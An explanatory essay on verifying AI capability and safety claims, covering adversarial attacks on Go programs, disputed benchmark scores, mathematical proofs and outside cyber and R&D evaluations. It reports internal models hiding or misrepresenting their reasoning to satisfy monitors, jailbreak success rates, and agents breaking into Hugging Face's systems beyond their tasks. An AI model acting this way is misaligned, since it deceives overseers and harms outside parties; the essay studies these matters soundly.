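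One new attack on the December 2023 network relied on the rule against repeating an earlier position, rather than on a ring. The attacker set up a position in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of that rule. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its network received a signal marking the forbidden moves. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but it worked less well against deeper searches.

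For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds in all. The final KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had already trained against. But the last attacker in the series still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 positions, after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defence had. A new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence had made the program harder to beat, at least for an attacker with limited computing power.

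The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. All the programs known to fall for the trap probably used *convolutional* networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and a large ring is hard to recognise piece by piece. The team trained a new program with a transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes this program as "just shy of superhuman". A retrained attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games, and even the original attacker won 2.5 per cent when the program searched only 512 positions.

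Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause and suspected training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that reason as it does. An experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates this explanation. They trained a convolutional network and a convolutional-transformer hybrid on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. Each network then played the original attacker from 24 positions with a ring already on the board. The convolutional network fell for the trap in 70 per cent of games, and the hybrid in 24 per cent. Perhaps the rings are too rare in ordinary games, whether people or programs play them, for a network to learn much about them.

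The drop from 70 to 24 per cent is encouraging, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network. KataGo's first patch also looked excellent until someone trained a new attacker against it.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, described two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that further training could fix, or there might always be another exploit, however many its developers fixed. The evidence up to 2024 leans towards the second, though nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the same ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, and a novice can learn how from a short explanation.

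Tseng and colleagues still saw some hope of solving the problem. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, so a program that had practised against enough different attacks might become safe. The difficulty was finding those attacks, which in the nine-round contest took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Searches that need less computing power would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, called MADRID, that doesn't train an attacker but looks for situations in which a system plays badly.

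### What this implies about AlphaGo

Any judgement about AlphaGo has to rest on related programs. Tseng and colleagues list six that are vulnerable to the ring trap: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, and the closed-source Golaxy and FineArt. Because a list of successful attacks would leave out any program that resisted, these six are not a random sample. They also share much of their design, and the shared parts come from DeepMind's papers. This makes them more relevant to AlphaGo, though it would be a serious objection to generalising from them to every kind of AI.

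DeepMind's own researchers have provided the closest evidence. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained attackers against two Go programs that followed the published AlphaZero method. The stronger program won about 77 per cent of the games between the two. But it was also easier to exploit, and an attacker won roughly 40 per cent of games against it, compared with 20 per cent against the weaker program. Of the two poker programs, Slumbot and Act1, the stronger had also been easier to exploit.

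When the team trained the attacker in stages, against gradually deeper search, its win rate rose to around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing 90 per cent only when the program did not search, and 65 per cent when it searched 800 positions a move. They estimated that with 800 positions a move the program was at least as good as a top-200 professional, and possibly superhuman. The program was a copy of AlphaZero, not the system from the famous matches, but DeepMind's staff had trained it using DeepMind's methods, and it still had a serious weakness.

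The main reason to doubt that AlphaGo shared KataGo's weakness is that it learned differently. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the version that beat Lee Sedol studied 30 million positions from human games before it played itself. This might have given it a sounder understanding of rings than KataGo's. The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests otherwise, since their conventional network learned entirely from human games and mostly failed. However, that network was small and started from positions where the trap was already set, which AlphaGo might have avoided.

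Weaknesses also vary between versions of the same program. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones. An attacker built for KataGo would probably win few games against AlphaGo without further training. But a person who understood the idea behind the trap could adapt it, as people did with the other programs.

AlphaGo very probably had some weakness that a purpose-built attacker could have found, because every comparable program that researchers have seriously attacked has proved exploitable. The ring trap in particular seems more likely than not to have worked, though this is less certain. If DeepMind still has a working copy, a strong amateur who knows the trap could usefully test this in an afternoon. Several quick wins would confirm that AlphaGo was exploitable, but several losses would not rule out some other weakness.

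### "Superhuman" in normal play

A defender of AlphaGo can reply that "superhuman" always referred to normal play, in which KataGo remains far above any human despite the ring trap. Human champions may also have exploitable habits, but nobody can search for them by playing for months against a champion who never adapts.

The reply is right about the capability claim. The title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes too far if it means that people are better at Go than the programs, because the people who beat KataGo used one trick and would lose if they played normally. But the comparison with human champions is limited, because a champion who fell into the ring trap would look out for it in the next game, while the frozen KataGo kept losing to it.

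The reply does not justify the broader claim that a system with such a good record will not fail badly. Wang and colleagues allowed that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argued that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to make a system robust, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the training is already competitive. Both could be true, and researchers can find out how far the result generalises only by attacking strong systems in other fields.

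Timbers and colleagues offered a more practical defence, writing that a developer might reasonably give more weight to ordinary results than to the worst case if opponents have too little access to the system to probe it. This makes sense for a program that plays a few exhibition games and is then withdrawn, but it is less reassuring for one that stays in use, because a weakness found in an open system may also exist in a closed one. People used a trap against FineArt that came from attacks on KataGo, and it worked without access to FineArt's code.

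## When the system that made the result is not the one people can use

The researchers who beat KataGo had a copy of the program that had earned its reputation, but customers of the big AI companies often can't use the model that produced a result. A company may announce a result from an early version of a model and later sell a different model under the same name, so outsiders have to guess how much of the result still applies. Or it may publish a model's work without releasing the model, leaving outsiders to judge how much the work proves on its own.

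### Two models called o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. One of its headline results was its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored only 5 per cent earlier that year.

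The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the puzzles, ran the test itself, using 100 unpublished puzzles. This was close to a *held-out test*, in which the tester keeps the questions from the developer so that nobody can prepare the system for them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7 per cent with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. At the prices the foundation later applied, the run with 6 attempts cost $26 a puzzle and the run with 1,024 cost $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle the foundation had paid people.

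The public could not use this model. According to Simon Willison's live notes on the presentation, OpenAI offered it only to researchers who wanted to help with safety testing. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3 and confirmed that it was not the one the foundation had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41 per cent at its low setting and 53 per cent at medium.

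Luck does not explain the drop. Even between the preview's lower score and the released model's higher one, the gap is 23 points, with a rough 95 per cent range of 10 to 36. But several things had changed at once:

| | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the unpublished puzzles | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| What the settings varied | Number of attempts (6 or 1,024) | How long the model reasoned (low or medium) |
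| Direct training on ARC puzzles | Yes | No, according to OpenAI |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Tuned for chat and products | Not stated | Yes |

The released model was also smaller, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports.

"Low" meant a small number of attempts in December and a short period of reasoning in April, but press reports often paired the two "low" scores, 76 and 41 per cent. The foundation said that every setting of the released o3 used less computing than the version it had tested in December. The released model's high setting might have made a fairer comparison, but it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and got 82 per cent of those right. The foundation left that figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. The score on all 100 puzzles would have been about 30 per cent if every missing answer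 had been wrong, and about 93 per cent if every one had been right.

The effect of the difference in training is harder to judge. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant for training, but the foundation had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much it had helped. (The foundation's April post says, more loosely, 75 per cent of the "dataset", which would be a bigger advantage if it included other puzzles.) Outsiders could pay to run the released model many times on a puzzle, but only OpenAI could run the preview again, so nobody else could separate the effects of training, size and computing power.

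The December scores were genuine, and an outside body had measured them. They show that a model existed that could solve most of these puzzles, if someone was willing to pay for it. A customer in April could not use them to judge what to expect from the product. The April test measured a different system with the same name, so it was not a retest.

Later models have shown that AI can solve such puzzles. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 99.9 per cent when the foundation itself tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a successor with a new format, though only in a particularly powerful set-up. Set-ups still matter a good deal. OpenAI has described how two settings alone raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, on the same test. OpenAI's own figure for Astra rose from 98.6 per cent in a draft sent to journalists to 99.99 per cent in the published announcement.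 A spokesperson told Fortune that the company always checks its results before publication and that such adjustments are normal.

### A mathematics test that the developer had paid for

The o3 presentation included another score that the released model did not match in a later test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Epoch tested the released model itself and reported on 18 April 2025 that it scored about 10 per cent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

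Part of the explanation had been public from the start. According to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, an OpenAI executive had credited the December score to "aggressive test-time compute", meaning a lot of computing power used on each problem. OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score that matched what Epoch later found. People remembered the 25 per cent, though a careful reader would not have expected it from an ordinary product. During the April launch, a member of OpenAI's staff said the company had tuned the released model for speed and practical use, so its scores might differ from the demonstration's.

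The test had changed as well. Epoch used 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. This can account for only part of the drop. A score of 25.2 per cent on 180 problems means the model solved about 45. If the larger set contained the original 180, and the model had solved those 45 and none of the new ones, it would still have scored between 15 and 16 per cent. Epoch's figure was 10 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3½ points, so differences in the model or in how OpenAI ran it probably contributed too.

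Readers had another reason to be careful with the 25 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's funding until the company announced o3. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had both the questions and the answers, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the questions.

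This arrangement was understandable. Problems this hard are expensive to write, Epoch had approached several other possible funders first, and developers need hard problems to measure their own progress. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The released model's low score is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its word. A model trained on the answers should have done better than 10 per cent, but the model that scored 25 per cent was a different one.

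The planned set of 50 problems would have helped, but it was not quite a held-out test, because OpenAI would have had the questions and could have asked mathematicians to solve them. It was also so small that a model scoring 25 per cent could plausibly have a true success rate from 13 to 37 per cent.

A forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, described another difficulty for people who can see neither the problems nor the model. Some FrontierMath problems had turned out to be much easier for AI than their authors expected. If a new model's score rose from 30 to 60 per cent, an outsider could not tell whether it had become much better at mathematics or had only solved more of the easy problems. The post's author could only wait for the model's release and try it on a few problems of his own.

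### Twenty-seven versions of Llama

With o3, the public at least knew which model had earned the scores. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 with a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a rating much like Elo. The version that ranked second was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. The released version ranked 32nd.

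Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the Arena in a single month before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The Arena let a few large companies test as many variants as they liked and did not make them publish the scores.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good, and luck typically moved each one's rating by 10 points. The highest rating would, on average, be about 20 points above that variant's true strength. This inflation grows with the number of variants a company tests, and a rival that submits one model gets none.

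Meta could fairly reply that trying many versions and choosing the best is ordinary product development. If the variants really differ, much of the winner's lead is real, and the public benefits when the company releases that one. The bonus would disappear if the Arena discarded the votes from the selection stage and rated the chosen model only on new votes. But the public could not discount the bonus because it did not know about it, and it could not use the model that received it.

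Singh and colleagues accepted that private testing had good uses. They wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants, perhaps three at a time. The Arena's operators disputed their conclusions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena and had complained about its treatment there. Cohere's rivalry with other entrants does not affect the count of Meta's variants, but it is a reason for caution about the paper's claims of how much harm private testing did.

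They also found that testing on the Arena could end without an announcement. Of 243 public models, the operators had officially retired 47 but had quietly stopped showing 205. Most of those 205 had weights that anyone could download. The rating method relies on shared opponents to compare models, so a model that drops out early keeps a rating based on an outdated set of opponents.

### Two gold medals, two sets of markers

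All these disputes were about how many puzzles or problems a model solves, or how many votes it wins. A tester needs the model to check such a rate, but anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof without access to the system that wrote it.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school pupils. That score was the minimum for a gold medal. Both models solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English.

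OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists mark its model's proofs separately, and they settled on a score only when all three agreed. Google DeepMind had the IMO's coordinators mark its proofs by the criteria they used for the contestants. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's team, objected that OpenAI's markers did not have the official marking guide, and said that losing one point would have turned OpenAI's gold into a silver.

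The objection to OpenAI's medal claim is valid because OpenAI chose its own markers and its score was on the borderline, so a slightly stricter marker could have changed the medal. The objection matters much less for the mathematics, because both companies published their proofs and anyone who doubted OpenAI's markers could mark its proofs again.

Neither set of markers could check how the models had worked. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said correct proofs were valid whoever produced them, but the organisation could not confirm what methods or computing power the models had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. OpenAI said its model had worked under exam conditions, without tools or the internet. Google DeepMind said it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on Olympiad questions. Official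 marking made Google's score more trustworthy than OpenAI's, but the companies were the only source for how their models had worked.

Google released a version of its model to paying subscribers in August. It was faster than the version that had taken the Olympiad, but it reached only the bronze-medal standard in the company's own tests.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers on 372 problems, produced by another model it had not released. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model solved 63 per cent of these problems completely and special cases of a further 27 per cent.

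One of the papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and mathematicians had ruled them out only from a sliver at its edges. The model proved that none lie to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

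OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explained that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Within four days OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level. Outsiders could read all of this because the papers and their earlier versions stayed public. They can't examine a FrontierMath score in the same way because the problems are private.

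### What a computer check covers

About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code. When Lean accepts a proof, readers no longer have to follow the argument or trust the person or model that wrote it, but they still have to know which statement Lean has checked.

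Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The example states this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which makes it false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement without an error and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

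That error is harmless because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. Errors that make a theorem easier to prove are dangerous. If the code accidentally required a number to be both positive and zero, the theorem would be true only because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

How hard it is to rule this out varies enormously:

- The Lean statement of the zeta result takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which experts have checked. A mathematician who knows Lean can read it in minutes, and someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the computer check.
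- The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI.

The blog's author thought the successful proof of Axiom's theorem was the best evidence that its definitions were right. This is reasonable because the theorem states that a list is complete. A mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

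The blog counted 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It published whatever code it had, and the blog's author guessed that some of it was unfinished. A paper that comes with Lean code has therefore not necessarily had its main theorem checked in Lean, and anyone who wants to rely on a particular paper would need to check what its code covers.

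Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the check worked. Lean has had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through, so important results are worth checking with more than one program. Outsiders can run these checks whenever they like. In November Xena noted that people had not yet run all the tests on many of OpenAI's papers, but saw no reason to expect failures.

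### What the proofs do not tell a user

A checked proof shows that the theorem is true, but readers depend on OpenAI's account to know who found the proof. There is little reason to doubt that account here. A company might conceivably pass off one human expert's proof as its model's work, but no group of mathematicians could have secretly written 722 papers across so many fields.

How much help the model had is less certain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that two results did not follow the standard procedure. One was the zeta paper, which a person had also edited to make it easier to read. The other was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A prompt can contain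 a lot of help without anyone intending to cheat. For example, a model told that a conjecture is probably false need not spend hours trying to prove it.

OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, which companies often leave out. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on about 9 per cent and completely solved about 6 per cent. Without the total, an audience could have assumed from the 372 successes that the model hardly ever fails. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had given a success rate of 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. The two rates are comparable only if the two sets of problems were equally hard.

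A mathematician should not expect even the 9 per cent rate to hold for her own problem. OpenAI chose the 4,000, which were well-known open problems that many people had failed to solve. Hers might be much easier, or so obscure that the model has little information about the area. The count also doesn't distinguish between a model reporting that it is stuck, which wastes some of her time, and a model producing a convincing false proof, which may take up weeks of it.

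The cost per result depends on whether failed attempts are counted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service for individuals, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. But the model tried nearly 11 problems for each one on which it made progress. If each failure used as much computing as a success, the cost per success was something like $1,000 to $11,000, which is still very cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

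The proofs are also poor evidence about the model's other work. In mathematics, unusually, a computer or a specialist can catch a wrong answer before anyone acts on it, and OpenAI published only what it believed had passed such checks. A model that is right 9 per cent of the time can be extremely valuable when someone can discard the wrong answers, but the same record would be alarming in a system that gave medical advice, where nobody can sort good answers from bad as easily.

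A week before the release, an independent group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to stop using private models to attempt hard problems, because laboratories with better tools would get ahead of everyone else. The group also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI had consulted the group and followed some of its advice, but it defended testing its internal models on mathematics as a way to develop better tools for scientists sooner. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly, which is a fair reason for delay, especially if misuse of the model would be dangerous.

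The mathematicians could measure at least the success rate before the model is released. They could choose 100 unpublished problems of varying difficulty, have OpenAI run the model once on each under agreed conditions, and publish every answer, including the wrong ones. If the true rate was about 9 per cent, 100 problems would be enough to measure it to within about six percentage points.

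## Safety and security claims about models outsiders cannot run

A mathematician who doubts one of OpenAI's theorems can check the proof without the model that wrote it, but no one can check a safety claim this way, because it is about what a model will do in future. In 2026 the leading AI companies made several important safety and security claims about models that hardly anyone outside the companies could run. Outsiders checked some of these claims, but usually on terms the company had agreed to, and they could not always publish what they saw.

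### Why safety claims lose more when testing stops

If a model breaks into a well-defended test network once, that shows it can do it, even if the developer later withdraws the model. A clean safety record only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and only more testing can lower that limit. If testers see no harmful behaviour in 3,000 runs, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 1,000. If testing stops there and customers run the model a million times, the evidence still allows for nearly 1,000 harmful incidents.

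Opponents who looked for weaknesses in KataGo found them despite its good record. Language models pose a further problem because they may notice that they are being tested. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to researchers, the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, thousands of uneventful test runs prove very little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

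Refusal rates are a common kind of safety evidence. OpenAI reported that its model Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. The share of requests that succeeded fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. But if each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting help at least once.

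Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. An attacker can learn from each refusal, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The result also depends on how well OpenAI anticipated real attackers, because the test requests came from its own collection.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, was one of the outsiders that tested it. Its testing was close to independent because it designed its own tests and published the results, but it could test only what companies let it use.

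Its main test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker had to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

Three successes show that the model could do it, but not how often, because the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The network was also small and weakly defended, so the result did not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

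The institute later tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Luck could easily explain the rise from three to six. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which is better evidence of improvement.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to Claude Mythos in the institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute thought that hacking skill was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, one company can delay the spread of these abilities by holding back a model but cannot prevent it. The delay can still give defenders time to find and fix flaws.

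### Astra and the hardened network

Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release the model widely but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

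The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a much harder network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in unaided in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Test network | Successful runs |
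|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the run counts for Astra and reports that an unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under the test conditions is above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The median cost of a run was $168.

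The institute stated conditions that limit the result. The network had no active defenders, who in a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The models might well have succeeded without the extra access, but only a rerun with the error corrected could show whether they would have.

The third condition was that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. This was the right choice for measuring what the models could do, and the institute thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The claim that Astra is a capable hacker therefore has strong outside support. But the tests don't show whether the safeguards on the public version stop customers from using that ability. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as OpenAI's refusal rates.

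The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware. The model's success rate on hard challenges was 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite", which is some evidence that GPT-6 Astra's abilities have a limit. That evidence is much weaker than the evidence of what the model can do, because a longer attempt or better instructions might have produced a success.

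### Weaknesses in unnamed cryptography

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

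On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and said they would not disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

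The public can be fairly confident that the weaknesses are real. Agencies in two countries have vouched for them, and both companies have moved up their own switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They are unlikely to have taken on that much work just for publicity. The British confirmation is weaker evidence than a separate discovery would be, because the information came from the Americans. Its value depends on how much checking Britain's own experts did.

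It is much harder to know what the models did. The companies wrote that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". This phrase could describe a model that found an attack after a short prompt, or one that helped experts with part of a long calculation. The companies also did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, other laboratories might soon find it too, and if they had found different ones, there may be more to find.

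The public also has no way to check the claim that there is no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that the NSA, in a separate notice on 2 December, had called the discoveries "a significant threat". In their statement that day, all three US agencies said they saw no immediate, widespread threat, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The two may be compatible, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, which would be serious for state secrets but less urgent for most people. Without knowing which algorithms are affected, outsiders can't tell whether this is what the agencies meant.

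Secrecy is easy to defend here, because naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look while people still depend on it. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when the weaknesses did not affect any system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview, and other cryptographers could examine both. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

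The companies could still make their December claim easier to check later. Each could write a dated description of the attack and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. When it becomes safe to publish the description, outsiders could confirm that it was the original, but not how much of the work the model had done. A sealed copy of Deep Blue's logs, which IBM never handed over, would have served the same purpose.

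### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some safety claims concern the speed of a company's research. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, new abilities may arrive before anyone knows how to control them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, examined the question from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

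METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

The benchmark evidence supports "faster" more strongly than "twice as fast". Anthropic's scores on its main index of model ability had been rising 1.9 times as quickly as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' ability, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were.

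Much of the other evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

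Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another evaluator might have reached a different figure. A second group with the same access could test that. Even so, the public is better off than when it had only Anthropic's word.

METR also had access to a private version of the August risk report, which was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public wording, "less than two", may have been accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR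 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Testers who depend on a company for access can still criticise it in public, as METR has done with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher about a report from February, finding that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and questions.

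### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) reported that about 700 agents took part, and that agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

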